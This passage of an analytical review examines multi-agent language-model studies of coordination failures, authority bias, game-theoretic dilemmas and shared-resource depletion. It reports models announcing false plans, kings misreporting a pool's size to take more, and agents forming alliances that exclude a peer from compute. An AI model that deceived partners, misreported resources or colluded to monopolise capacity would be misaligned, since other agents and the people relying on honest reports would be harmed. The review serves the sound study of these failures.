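In the paper's formal definition, an agent multiplies the probability of the authority's preferred option by a weight before comparing the options. If the evidence alone gives plan A a probability of 0.8 and plan B, the authority's choice, 0.2, the agent will choose B once the weight exceeds 4. Such a weight would be reasonable if the clinician's record justified it, but here it came from a sentence in a prompt. The clinician was no more able than the others, so the team failed because it acted on false information about who was able, not because its members differed in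 ability.

Leaving out that sentence prevented the error completely. A designer who does not know which agent is reliable can therefore withhold titles and experience from the agents that make the final decision. But the simulation tested only one kind of remark. The fourth agent was also instructed to check only procedure, so no agent gave a second opinion on the plan itself after the clinician spoke.

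A majority can sway a decision, just as a title can. In another simulation from the same paper, agents argued over how to repair a faulty phone. Analysts who had read customer reviews favoured slowing the processor, while engineers who had read the diagnostic logs knew that the fault was in the software. With seven analysts and three engineers, a moderator that began on the engineers' side ended on the analysts' side in every run. With the numbers reversed, a moderator that began on the analysts' side moved to the correct answer in 75 per cent of runs. The moderator tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right, so a few well-informed agents in a large group are easy to ignore.

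One set of agents ignored a real expert despite strict instructions to defer, while another followed a false expert after a passing remark. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Pappu and colleagues' agents had one vote each and could compromise, whereas the last agent in the clinical pipeline wrote the plan alone and had two options. In both cases, an agent's influence depended more on how the group made its decision than on what that agent knew. Manheim warned in 2018 that agents can exploit the mechanisms a group uses to coordinate. The title of expert is one such mechanism, since whoever obtains it may control the result.

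### Announcements that agents read differently

A team can also fail to coordinate because its members disagree about what their messages mean. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six classic games, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others in turn, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the one it had announced. It then rated its trust in each of the others. Each game lasted ten rounds, and Shi and colleagues repeated each line-up 20 times.

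The mismatch was greatest in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more in enjoyment and pays only 1.20 more, so switching benefits that diner whatever the others order. The other four also pay 1.20 more each. Each diner gains 3.00 if everyone orders cheap but only 2.00 if everyone orders expensive. The diners' goals overlap because they all prefer everyone ordering cheap to everyone ordering expensive, but the game is partly a conflict rather than a pure test of coordination because each does best by being the only one to order expensive.

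A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Among four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 to their 2.37. These averages would result if the majority always ordered the expensive dish and the Llama agent ordered the cheap one about half the time among Claude agents and about a third of the time among GPT agents. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth.

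Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in how the models treat announcements. In their account, Llama acts as if an announcement were a commitment and orders the cheap option when the others say they will. GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk, the game theory term for messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. The Llama agent earned even less when it announced last, after hearing all the others (0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents), which suggests that the problem was how it used the messages rather than a lack of them.

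Some of their results do not fit this explanation well. They report deception rates of 79 per cent for the GPT majority and only 14 per cent for the Claude majority. If the Claude agents nearly always ordered the expensive dish, as the payoffs imply, they must usually have announced it honestly, so misplaced trust can explain only some of the Llama agent's orders of the cheap dish. The Llama agent also lost more among the honest Claude agents than among the deceptive GPT agents. In groups made up entirely of Llama agents, nearly all announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. A tendency to order the cheap dish, whatever anyone announces, would explain much of this.

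The experiment does not show that the exploited agent was less able. All-Llama groups earned 2.99 each, while all-Claude and all-GPT groups earned 2.00, so the model that lost in a mixed group did best in a group of its own. Even the mixed group of one Llama and four Claude agents earned slightly more in total than five Claude agents would have (10.50 against 10.00), at the Llama agent's expense. The cause was a difference in behaviour that ranking agents by general skill would not predict. The mix of models also matters. Shi and colleagues report that two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned 4.38 each and finished 2.85 ahead. That could happen only if the GPT agents often ordered the cheap dish, which they never did in a group of their own, so this result needs checking.

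Knowing more about the others' intentions did not improve the outcome either. When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude and GPT agents, both models began by announcing that they would order the cheap option and then ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing their expensive orders truthfully, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale. They still earned only 2.00 each, a third less than if they had ordered the cheap option.

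The gap between models is smaller in most of the other games. In some, an agent that trusts too much does not enrich anyone. In Weakest Link, each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. An agent that works hard while another does little lowers its own payoff without raising anyone else's. In Public Goods, a trusting agent can enrich others, because each token it gives to a common pool lowers its own payoff by 0.70 and raises every other player's by 0.30. Yet the gap never exceeded 0.45, because the agents gave little. Uniform groups earned between 5.15 and 5.59, close to the 5.00 that players get by giving nothing and well below the 7.50 they would get by giving everything.

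A large gap can also arise without exploitation. In the El Farol game, a player who goes to a bar earns 10 if fewer than half the players go and loses 5 otherwise, while a player who stays at home earns nothing. Shi and colleagues report gaps below 0.40 for this game in their summary, but their detailed results include one of 8.51. It arose when one Claude agent played with four Llama agents, which nearly always stayed at home. The Claude agent took a place that the others left unused, and the Llama agents earned about as little as they did in an all-Llama group.

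Conversely, a small payoff gap between minority and majority can hide a loss to everyone. Five Claude agents playing Weakest Link always chose full effort and earned 5.00 each. When a GPT agent that announced first replaced one of them, all five earned about 3.8 each. Comparing the minority's payoff with the majority's does not reveal this loss, because the two were nearly equal. Yet this is the clearest coordination failure in the study, because the same outcome was best for every player and the group did not reach it.

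Shi and colleagues propose, but did not test, penalties for agents that break their announcements and explicit instructions about what an announcement means. In the meantime, they advise testing the actual combination of models before relying on it. The behaviour of the Claude and GPT diners gives some reason to doubt that clearer messages would be enough when ordering the expensive dish is always in a diner's own interest.

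### Work that waits for slow agents

In many joint tasks, as in Weakest Link, the result depends on the last or worst contribution. A software release isn't ready until the last agent finishes its part, however quickly the others finished theirs. Distributed-systems engineers call a machine that holds up the rest a straggler.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply what engineers know about distributed systems to teams of language-model agents. They predict that slow agents will delay a team more when one agent assigns all the work in advance, because nobody takes over a slow agent's share. A team whose members pick their own tasks as they become free avoids this problem, but its members exchange more messages and are more likely to overwrite one another's files.

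The way tasks are assigned can determine whether a slow agent helps or delays a team. Suppose four agents have 20 independent tasks to complete, and three of them need one minute per task while the fourth needs three. If each agent is assigned five tasks in advance, the team finishes in 15 minutes. If the agents take tasks from a common list, the fast ones complete six each and the slow one two, so the team finishes in 6 minutes. The three fast agents alone would need 7 minutes.

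An assigner that knew the speeds could also get the work done in 6 minutes by giving the slow agent two tasks from the start. The delay occurs when agents differ in speed and the assignment ignores the difference, much as B's bid did in Manheim's model. With a common list, nobody needs to know the speeds beforehand, because faster agents return for more work sooner.

This works less well when tasks depend on one another. Mieczkowski and colleagues use Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job can run on s equal machines if a fraction p of it can run in parallel:

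speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Under Amdahl's law, five agents can speed up a job by a factor of at most about 3.6 when 90 per cent of the work can run in parallel, and about 1.2 when only 20 per cent can. The law assumes that all agents work at the same speed. If a slow agent handles the part that cannot be split, the limit falls further. If that part is a tenth of the work and the agent is three times slower than the rest, it takes three tenths of the time that one fast agent would need for the whole job. Adding more agents then cannot speed up the job by more than a factor of 3.3, compared with 10 if all agents were equally fast. Giving the fastest agent the parts that others wait for avoids this loss.

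In their experiments, teams of one to five agents worked through 20 programming tasks with many or few dependencies. When the agents received their tasks in advance, speed-ups were largest for the most independent tasks, as the law predicts, though teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the limit even on those tasks. Mieczkowski and colleagues report stragglers, among other problems, in teams that organised themselves. Every team consisted of copies of one model, so these results show that delays can arise without any lasting difference in ability. They do not show how much worse the delays become when one agent is always slow.

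### Learners that stop contributing

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error from rewards. When several learn together and receive a single reward for the whole team, a weaker member can stop working altogether. Peter Sunehag and colleagues described this in 2017 as the lazy agent problem.

Suppose two agents collect objects in a maze, and one learns first and earns the team 10 points per game. The other is still exploring at random and often blocks its partner, so the team earns only 7 points when the second agent moves. If both were skilled, they would earn 18. But in the second agent's experience so far, moving lowers the team's score by 3 points, so it learns to stand still and never learns to collect objects.

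The two agents may run the same program and differ only in early luck, which learning then turns into a lasting difference in skill. The underlying problem is again a lack of information. Neither agent can tell from a team reward of 7 which of them earned it or which one got in the way, and neither sees everything the other does.

To remedy this, Sunehag and colleagues tested splitting the estimate of the team's future reward into a sum of separate estimates, one for each agent, based on what that agent sees and does. Training adjusts the estimates so that their sum matches the team's reward. An agent can then learn that its own action was useful even if the team did badly for another reason. In their small two-agent games, this worked better than having one learner control both agents. But a sum cannot represent every task. If two agents must lift a box together, the value of one agent's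 effort depends on whether the other is lifting, and adding separate estimates cannot capture that.

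## How an agent with more power can exhaust a shared resource

An agent's position alone may give it enough power to take the resource the whole group depends on. *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) measured the effect of such power in a game played by people, and a later study had language models play the same game.

### A king among students

The experiment involved 280 students in 70 anonymous groups of four, and each group played once. In half of the six versions, the group began with a common pool of 120 dollars. Each member i chose an amount z_i to take, in steps of 3 dollars, and earned

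z_i/3 + (120 − Σ z_j)/4,

which is a third of what that member took plus a quarter of what everyone left behind. Taking 3 dollars therefore paid the taker 1 dollar and cost each of the four members 75 cents. The taker came out 25 cents ahead, and the group as a whole lost 2 dollars. A group that took nothing earned 120 dollars in total, while one that emptied the pool earned 40.

Cox and colleagues compared three distributions of power in this game:

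- Among equals, all four members chose at the same time and could take up to 30 dollars each (9 groups).
- With a boss, three workers chose first. The boss saw their choices and then chose, under the same limit of 30 dollars (8 groups).
- With a king, three peasants chose first, again up to 30 dollars each. The king saw their choices and could then take everything that was left (19 groups).

Groups of equals earned well above the minimum of 40 dollars. Groups with a boss earned less on average, but the difference in how much these two kinds of group left in the pool was not statistically significant (p = 0.71). Groups with a king left far less than either. So moving last did little harm by itself, and most of the damage came from combining it with an unlimited right to take.

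The peasants took about 17 dollars each on average, which left about 70 for the king, who took about 48. These averages imply that the king earned roughly 22 dollars and each peasant 11. By taking 48 dollars rather than nothing, the average king gained 4 dollars and cost each peasant 12.

With a king in the group, the peasants also took significantly more than members of equal groups did, so some of the loss occurred before the king moved. Taking less might not have helped them, because the amount the first three players left did not significantly predict how the last player behaved.

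In the other half of the experiment, the players could reach the same payoffs from a different starting point. Each had 10 private dollars and could contribute to a common fund, where every contribution tripled. A king could take from the fund after the peasants had contributed. Kings took an average of 0.63 dollars in this version and 18.16 in the common-pool version, measured on the same scale, although the peasants had left them similar amounts in both.

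Cox and colleagues explain the gap by reciprocity. A peasant who contributes private money gives the king a gift, while a peasant who withdraws money from a common fund leaves the king worse off, and the king feels less generous in return. The difference surprised them, so they doubled the number of groups in both king versions, and it held up. Rulers with the same power to take and the same payoffs can therefore take different amounts, depending on whether the money starts out private or in common.

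### Language models in the same roles

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) turned the common-pool game into a simulation called SovSim, in which four language-model agents play up to twelve rounds. The payoff formula is the same, but the pool renews itself. After each round, whatever remains doubles, up to a ceiling of 120, so the group can take half of the stock each round without shrinking it. From a full pool, that is 15 per agent. If less than 12 remains after a round, the pool collapses and the game ends.

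Borah kept the equal, boss and king versions and added another, in which the king announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose. The king knows the true size but may announce a false one, and the peasants know that the announcement may be false. Each of eleven models played each version five times, filling all four roles in each run. The table shows the survival rate, the share of runs in which the pool lasted to the final round.

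| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
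| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Compared with the same model's rate among equals, survival fell by an average of 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king and 87.3 per cent with a king who could misreport. The last figure is the average over the eleven models, although the abstract describes it as the largest fall. Eight of the models lost the pool in every run with a king who could misreport.

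Five runs per model is a small sample, and for some models the repeated runs add little evidence. Borah set the models to choose their most likely output at every step, so the runs often came out alike. With a king, the pool lasted exactly one round in all five Gemma runs and exactly two in all five Llama runs. The difference between equals and kings remained when Borah increased the randomness of GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's outputs. With a king, GPT-4o's survival rate dropped to 80 per cent at the higher settings, and GPT-4o-mini's stayed at zero.

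Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made no real difference to the same two models either, so they were not simply acting out what they had read about kings.

### Measuring what the leader takes

To measure the dominant agent's part in a collapse, Borah uses the leader extraction rate. Let z_t be what the boss or king takes in round t, R_t what the other three have left for it, and m the number of rounds the pool lasts. The rate is

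(1/m) Σ z_t / R_t.

If three peasants each take 15 from a full pool, 75 remain. A king who then takes 15 has a rate of 20 per cent for that round, and a king who takes all 75 has a rate of 100 per cent.

Across the eleven models, a higher rate went with an earlier collapse (a correlation of −0.86). Much of this correlation follows from the rules, since a king who takes everything ends the game at once. The rate can also mislead, because it averages rounds of very different importance. Llama's king took 60 of the 75 available in the first round and nothing in the second, which gives a rate of 40 per cent. That is slightly below the 42 per cent of o3's kings, whose pools lasted more than three times as long on average.

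The leader does not always cause the damage. In the o4-mini runs with a king, the peasants took an average of 27 each in the first round, so the pool was already overused before the king moved. In the Gemini runs, every peasant exceeded its equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, while the king exceeded its share in only one round out of twelve. If three peasants each take at least 18 from a full pool, the king can take at most 6 for the stock to recover fully. Gemini's king saw the peasants' choices before making its own, so it could offset their excess, and it took little enough to keep the pool going.

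### What a patient king would do

Suppose the pool holds 120 and the three peasants take 15 each in every round. If the king also takes 15, 60 is left, which doubles back to 120. The king earns 15/3 + 60/4 = 20 in that round and can do the same in the next. If it takes the remaining 75 instead, it earns 25 but leaves nothing in the pool for later rounds.

| King's plan | King's total | Each peasant's total |
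|---|---|---|
| Take nothing for twelve rounds | 225 | 285 |
| Take 15 in every round | 240 | 240 |
| Take 15 for eleven rounds, then all 75 | 245 | 225 |
| Take all 75 in the first round | 25 | 5 |

The early grab gains the king $5 in the first round and loses it more than $200 afterwards. Smaller excesses also lose the king money. Before the last round, each extra dollar beyond 15 gains the king about 8 cents but removes two dollars from the next round's pool, of which the king's quarter share would be 50 cents. A selfish king does best by taking everything only in the final round, because there is no next pool.

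This depends on the peasants' restraint. If they always take as much as they can, up to 30 each, 30 remains for the king in the first round. The king would earn 10 by taking it but only 7.5 by leaving it, and the peasants would then take all of the 60 it grew into. A king who expects this has no selfish reason to leave anything in the pool.

As king, GPT-4o came close to the best plan for a purely selfish player who could think ahead. It typically took between 15 and 20 a round, then about 75 in the twelfth. Its stated reasoning changed at the same point, from keeping the pool stable to "there is no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". Borah nevertheless calls GPT-4o the most cooperative of the models, and two human readers classed 90 per cent of a small sample of its reasoning as king as concerned with others' welfare. The survival rate cannot distinguish a cooperative king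 from a selfish one who plans ahead, because it counts a pool as surviving even if the king drains it in the last round.

Kings that emptied the pool at once reduced their own earnings. GPT-4o-mini's king took about 73 of the 76 units available in the first round and earned roughly a tenth of what it could have earned by taking less each round. Yet the models could recognise the better policy when Borah tested the skills separately. GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount in all 50 questions, and all six models tested on a choice between taking the maximum now and taking less for longer chose the better plan at least 92 per cent of the time.

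The instructions may have contributed to the failure. The templates give the formula for an agent's payoff "this month" and the number of months remaining, but do not tell the agent to maximise its total over the twelve months. Equal players read the same formula and mostly did well, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation. But it would tempt a king more, because a king who takes 75 instead of 15 gains 5 that month, while an equal player who takes 30 instead of 15 gains only 1.25. Asking the king to maximise its twelve-month total would show how much of the failure comes from short-sightedness that a better prompt could remove.

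Borah also compares the models' first-round choices as king with those of students, but counts the total taken for the models and only the amount beyond a 30-dollar share for the students. On those measures, Borah finds GPT-4o closest to the students, at 17.40 against 18.16, and the greediest models taking three to four times as much as the students. In total, the students took about 48. GPT-4o took about a third of that, and o3, GPT-5 and o4-mini also took less than the students. Only Llama and GPT-4o-mini took more, at 60 and about 73. Even comparing totals favours the models, because the students played a single round and had no future harvest to protect.

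### Limiting what one agent can take

The boss and king versions of SovSim differ only in the limit on the leader, and comparing them shows that a cap can prevent much of the harm without changing an agent's motives. Across the six models that Borah analysed in detail, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. In 30 matched pairs of runs, it lasted longer under the boss in 22, equally long in 7 and for a shorter time in one. The effect was largest for GPT-5, whose pool lasted all twelve rounds under a boss and fewer than four under a king.

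But a cap on the leader does not make the group equal. GPT-5's boss took about 30 in every round, while its workers took about 9 each. The total of 57 was just below the 60 the pool could replace, so the boss could take that much without shrinking the pool because the workers held back. The boss earned about 26 a round and each worker about 19, whereas with an equal split of 60 everyone would have earned 20. The group's total payoff was slightly higher than in the version with equals (942 against 925), because the agents left a little more in the pool. This is a mild form of the outcome in which a resource survives but one agent benefits most.

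The cap does not guarantee that the pool survives. Four agents taking 30 each would empty a pool of 120 in a single round. Even if three workers take only 15 each, a boss who always takes 30 brings the stock down to 90 after the first round and 30 after the second, which is too little for everyone to take the same amounts in the third. The limit of 30 slows the depletion caused by one greedy agent, but the others still have to take less to sustain the pool. The GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini workers did not cut back. They exceeded their share in 59 and 66 per cent of their choices respectively, and neither model's pool ever survived when the group had a boss.

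A stricter rule that limited every agent, including the leader, to an eighth of the current stock would remove that dependence. Four agents could then take at most half the stock, and the remainder would double to at least the previous level. The agents could not cause a collapse, either deliberately or by mistake. SovSim did not test such a rule, which would require someone other than the agents to measure the stock and enforce the limit.

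The version with misreporting shows why the leader should not be the one who measures the pool. In the six models analysed, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Their instructions pointed out that they could, so these runs are weak evidence of how often a model would lie unprompted. Five of the six models usually understated the pool, which could lead the peasants to take less and leave more for the king. A quota based on the announced figure would have the same effect.

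Misreporting had a clearer effect on who got the resource than on how long it lasted. Compared with the plain king version, the king's extraction rate rose by about 9 percentage points and payoffs became significantly less equal. The pool collapsed 0.7 rounds sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Lying adds little to a king's power to destroy the pool because the king can already take everything.

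The boss's cap is closer to a fixed quota than to Ostrom's rising penalties, which Borah compares it to, because a boss cannot exceed the cap and so nobody has to punish a boss. SovSim had no penalties, and its agents could not talk to one another, form coalitions or remove a king. Real communities use these means to restrain powerful members, so the results apply to groups that have none of them.

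The SovSim results also concern only the power that comes from an agent's role. All four agents in a run used the same model, so the king was never more skilled than its peasants. A strong model made king over weaker ones might take more, because it plans better for itself, or less, because it sees that taking less now leaves more for later. These results don't show which it would do.

### Capturing the cheap hours

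Controlling the order in which agents use a shared resource can have much the same effect as controlling the resource itself. In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, three agents, A, B and C, share one graphics processor, a chip used for heavy computation. Each agent has to run a 6-hour first stage and then a 4-hour second stage. The processor costs 30 dollars an hour for the first 20 hours and 150 dollars an hour for the next 24. Each agent starts with 180 dollars, just enough to run the first stage at the lower rate, and receives 500 dollars when it completes that stage.

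The agents queue in the order A, B, C. An agent that finishes a stage goes to the back and may use a "guarantee" to move one other agent to the front. A can finish its first stage and move C ahead of B, and C can then do the same for A. If A and C keep doing this, they run four stages in exactly 20 hours and use up the cheap time. B has 180 dollars and cannot afford to start at the higher price.

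The paper calls this priority monopolisation, a formal version of resource capture. A set of agents monopolises a resource if it takes nearly all the capacity over the period while at least one agent outside the set gets less than the minimum it needs to finish its task.

A used the guarantee in four of the six trials and never promoted B. C promoted A in four trials and B in the other two. The agents sometimes described the exchange as building an alliance, and A once wrote that promoting C would unsettle its competitors at no cost to itself. When guarantees were free, A and C tended to keep cooperating until both had finished, but when each use cost 80 dollars, the alliance usually broke down after A had finished both stages and C only one.

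The fee made capture less frequent, but it may not have made the group better off. Under the simulation's rules, the three jobs need 30 hours in total, and only 20 hours are cheap. If nobody uses a guarantee, the three agents use 18 of the cheap hours to complete their first stages. The remaining 2 are too few for a second stage, which would then cost 600 dollars, and each agent has only 500. The agents therefore finish no jobs under the ordinary queue, compared with two under the alliance and one under the short-lived alliance with the fee.

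B was excluded, but any schedule that completed two jobs would have excluded one of the agents. The experiment shows that agents can form an alliance through a rule that lets them trade places, but it does not show that capture wastes capacity that would otherwise have served everyone. Showing that would require either a window with at least 30 cheap hours or the same three agents returning each day, to see whether B always lost. If they did return each day, a rota that left out a different agent each time would keep the alliance's output without always excluding B.

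A shortage can also arise when no agent captures the resource. *Emergent Risks* classifies this separately as competitive resource overreach, in which agents' individual demands congest a limited resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) isolates a case in which four copies of one model acted as households that generate electricity by day and need it at night. The households could store energy privately, cut their own use, or draw on a shared reserve. All had equal access, none had priority, and they could not communicate. Each aimed to keep its own electricity running.

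The reserve refilled fastest at an intermediate level and more slowly when it was nearly empty or nearly full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the refill rate and kept demand fixed. Groups of GPT, Gemini and Grok agents all preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed the maximum refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace, ranging from 1.04 to 1.48 across the three model families. By rounds 5 to 7, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest, and after that the same agents had less electricity.

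Each household could have cut its use, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even self-interested households would have sustained the reserve if they gave enough weight to later rounds. The agents instead behaved impatiently, much like the hasty kings in SovSim. But no household had more power than another, and the whole group bore the loss. An empty reserve therefore doesn't prove that one agent captured the resource, and limiting only the strongest agent would not have helped these households.

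### Races decided by speed

When a rule gives a resource to whoever arrives first, agents with faster computing have an advantage in getting it. On stock exchanges, for example, when new information changes what a share is worth, offers to trade at the old price remain open for a moment. Other firms race to accept these offers while the firms that made them race to cancel. The exchange processes messages in order of arrival, so a tiny lead decides who gets the trade.

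Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, published in 2022. Ordinary trading records show only the winners, so the researchers used London Stock Exchange messages that included failed attempts. For the shares of the largest companies, they found about one race per minute per share. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20 per cent of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of all wins and losses, which shows that few firms compete at this speed, although the same firm may not always win.

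An average race was worth only about half of the smallest permitted price step, but by the paper's estimate the races added up to around 5 billion dollars a year in the world's stock markets. A market design without such races would cut investors' cost of trading by an estimated 17 per cent. One such design collects orders over a short interval and processes them together, so fast firms would keep their computers but would no longer gain an advantage by arriving a few millionths of a second earlier.

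## Whether more able agents take more, or carry the others

A more able agent with the same rights as the others could exploit them, as Hammond and colleagues suggest stronger agents might, by out-negotiating them or harvesting a common stock faster than they can. Or it could end up doing most of the group's work while the others benefit for free. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson expected this kind of free-riding in groups of people and described it as a tendency for the small to exploit the great.

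### Why the largest member pays

Olson studied public goods, which benefit every member of a group, including those who did not help provide them. Suppose three coding agents share automated tests, and spending T credits on maintaining the tests is worth 40√T credits to the group. Agent A receives half of this benefit because most of the tests cover its code, and B and C receive a quarter each. Each agent keeps spending as long as one more credit brings it at least one credit of benefit.

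Once the group has spent T credits in total, the next credit is worth 20/√T to the group. A gets half of that, so it stops at 100 credits, where its share of the next credit's value falls to 1. B and C get a quarter each and would stop at 25 on their own, so they spend nothing once A has spent 100. A gains 200 credits and spends 100, while B and C gain 100 each and spend nothing. All three end up 100 credits better off, although A had twice as much at stake as either of the others.

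Inequality also helps this group. If each agent received a third of the benefit, spending would stop at about 44 credits and the group's net gain would be 222 instead of 300. Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone.

"Great" here refers to an agent's stake rather than its skill, but skill can have the same effect. An agent that can maintain tests with half the effort will keep maintaining them after the others have stopped. The argument assumes that nobody can take away what A provides, so it holds for a test suite but not for a common-pool resource such as fish.

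### Unequal budgets and unequal skill

When the same agents meet repeatedly, they can stop contributing to punish one that has stopped. Oliver Hauser, Christian Hilbe, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak studied how inequality affects this threat in *Social Dilemmas among Unequals* (2019). In the linear form of their model, player i starts each round with an endowment e_i and contributes a fraction x_i of it. The player's productivity r_i multiplies that contribution, and all n players share the proceeds equally. Player i therefore earns

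(1 − x_i)e_i + (1/n) Σ r_j x_j e_j.

For AI agents, the endowment could be a computing budget and the productivity a skill. Each r_i lies between 1 and n, so contributing helps the group but costs the contributor. Let δ be the probability of another round. In a group of two, the harshest response to a player that stops contributing is never to contribute again. Facing that threat, player 1 does best to keep contributing everything if

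δ r_2 e_2 ≥ (2 − r_1) e_1.

The left side reflects what player 1 would lose in later rounds, which is little when player 1 is rich and its partner is poor. The right side reflects what player 1 would save by keeping its endowment.

For example, A has a productivity of 1.8, B has 1.2, and they divide an endowment of 60 between them.

| Endowments of A and B | Lowest δ at which A contributes | Lowest δ at which B contributes | Joint earnings if both contribute everything |
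|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 90 |
| 40 and 20 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 96 |
| 20 and 40 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 84 |
| 55 and 5 | none | 0.04 | 105 |

With equal endowments, B is harder to keep cooperating because it gets back only 60 cents of every dollar it contributes. Giving A a larger endowment makes A's contributions more valuable to B, so B has more to lose if A stops contributing. If δ is 0.4, full cooperation is possible only in the second row. But in the last row, A would earn 52.5 by cooperating and 55 by keeping its money, so no threat from B can make it cooperate.

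Hauser and colleagues found that extreme inequality prevents cooperation, but that some inequality of endowments can be necessary for it when players differ in productivity. They also ran an experiment with people in which they varied both endowments and productivity. Joint welfare was highest when the more productive players had the larger endowments, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive players had them.

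For a team of agents, this supports giving the most able member the larger budget, up to a point. The weaker member still gains more. In the second row each player earns 48, which is 28 more than B started with and 8 more than A started with.

### Strong models and one careless partner

In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, five language-model agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and simultaneously. A mayor then announces what each one caught, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, as the pool does in SovSim, so each agent can sustainably catch 10 tons from a full lake. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses.

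Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the original study and added mixed groups in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They used models from 2024, which newer ones have long overtaken, so the results are useful for understanding how a mixed group succeeds or fails but are weak evidence about any current model.

| Group | Months survived, out of 12 | Average catch per agent, in tons |
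|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 119.4 |
| 5 GPT-4-Turbo | 12.0 | 120.0 |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 95.9 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | 23.6 |
| 4 GPT-4-Turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 32.3 |

Five GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. In one run with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, GPT-4o-mini again took 20 tons while the others took 10 each. The DeepSeek-V3 agents then proposed a limit of 10 tons, and GPT-4o-mini kept to it the next month. These mixed groups caught about a fifth less per agent than groups of five DeepSeek-V3 agents, and their members' catches were nearly equal. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, therefore caught almost five times as much as it did among its own copies, while the stronger DeepSeek-V3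 agents caught less than they did without it.

Groups with two careless agents usually failed. The paper gives the number of runs as five in one place and three in another, but the results fit three. The groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents lasted 3, 4 and 12 months, which gives exactly the published average and standard deviation. The average of 6.3 months therefore describes none of the runs, and without the 12-month run this line-up would clearly have failed.

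The group with GPT-4-Turbo is harder to explain, because that model managed the lake perfectly when grouped with copies of itself. Curvo and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini cut its catch after talking to these partners too. One possibility is that the group settled on 10 tons each, which is sustainable only when the lake is full. A first catch of 60 tons leaves 40, which grow to 80. If everyone then takes 10, the stock falls to 30, grows to 60, falls to 10 and grows to 20, and the lake is empty in the fourth month, roughly when these groups failed. In the DeepSeek-V3 run, one agent took only 6 tons in the second month. If this explanation is right, strong agents cannot save the lake by taking their fair share, and at least some of them have to take less to make up for the damage.

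Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can influence weak ones to cooperate. The change in GPT-4o-mini's behaviour fits that conclusion, but groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini never reached a second month, so it is unclear whether it would have cut back on its own after seeing the lake shrink. GPT-4o-mini also didn't need strong partners to cooperate. When the instructions stated the sustainable catch and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone took more, five GPT-4o-mini agents lasted all twelve months and caught the maximum of 120 tons each. The agents had these instructions before the first harvest, when partners would not yet have given any advice.

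### One restrained model among four others

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested much newer models in teams of five that could not communicate. The agents moved around a grid, saw only their surroundings, and had instructions to count only their own score. Each episode consisted of five trials of up to 400 steps with the same hidden rules, and agents carried written notes from one trial to the next. There were two games:

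- In OpenCleanup, apples grow only while a polluted river is clean enough. Cleaning takes time away from eating and requires a tool, which an agent makes by picking up two parts in the right order. Seven of the 16 possible orders work, and the agents had to discover them.
- In OpenHarvest, an eaten apple grows back only while other apples hang nearby, so a patch that agents strip bare stays bare. An apple's value depends on its colour and ripeness, which the agents also had to work out.

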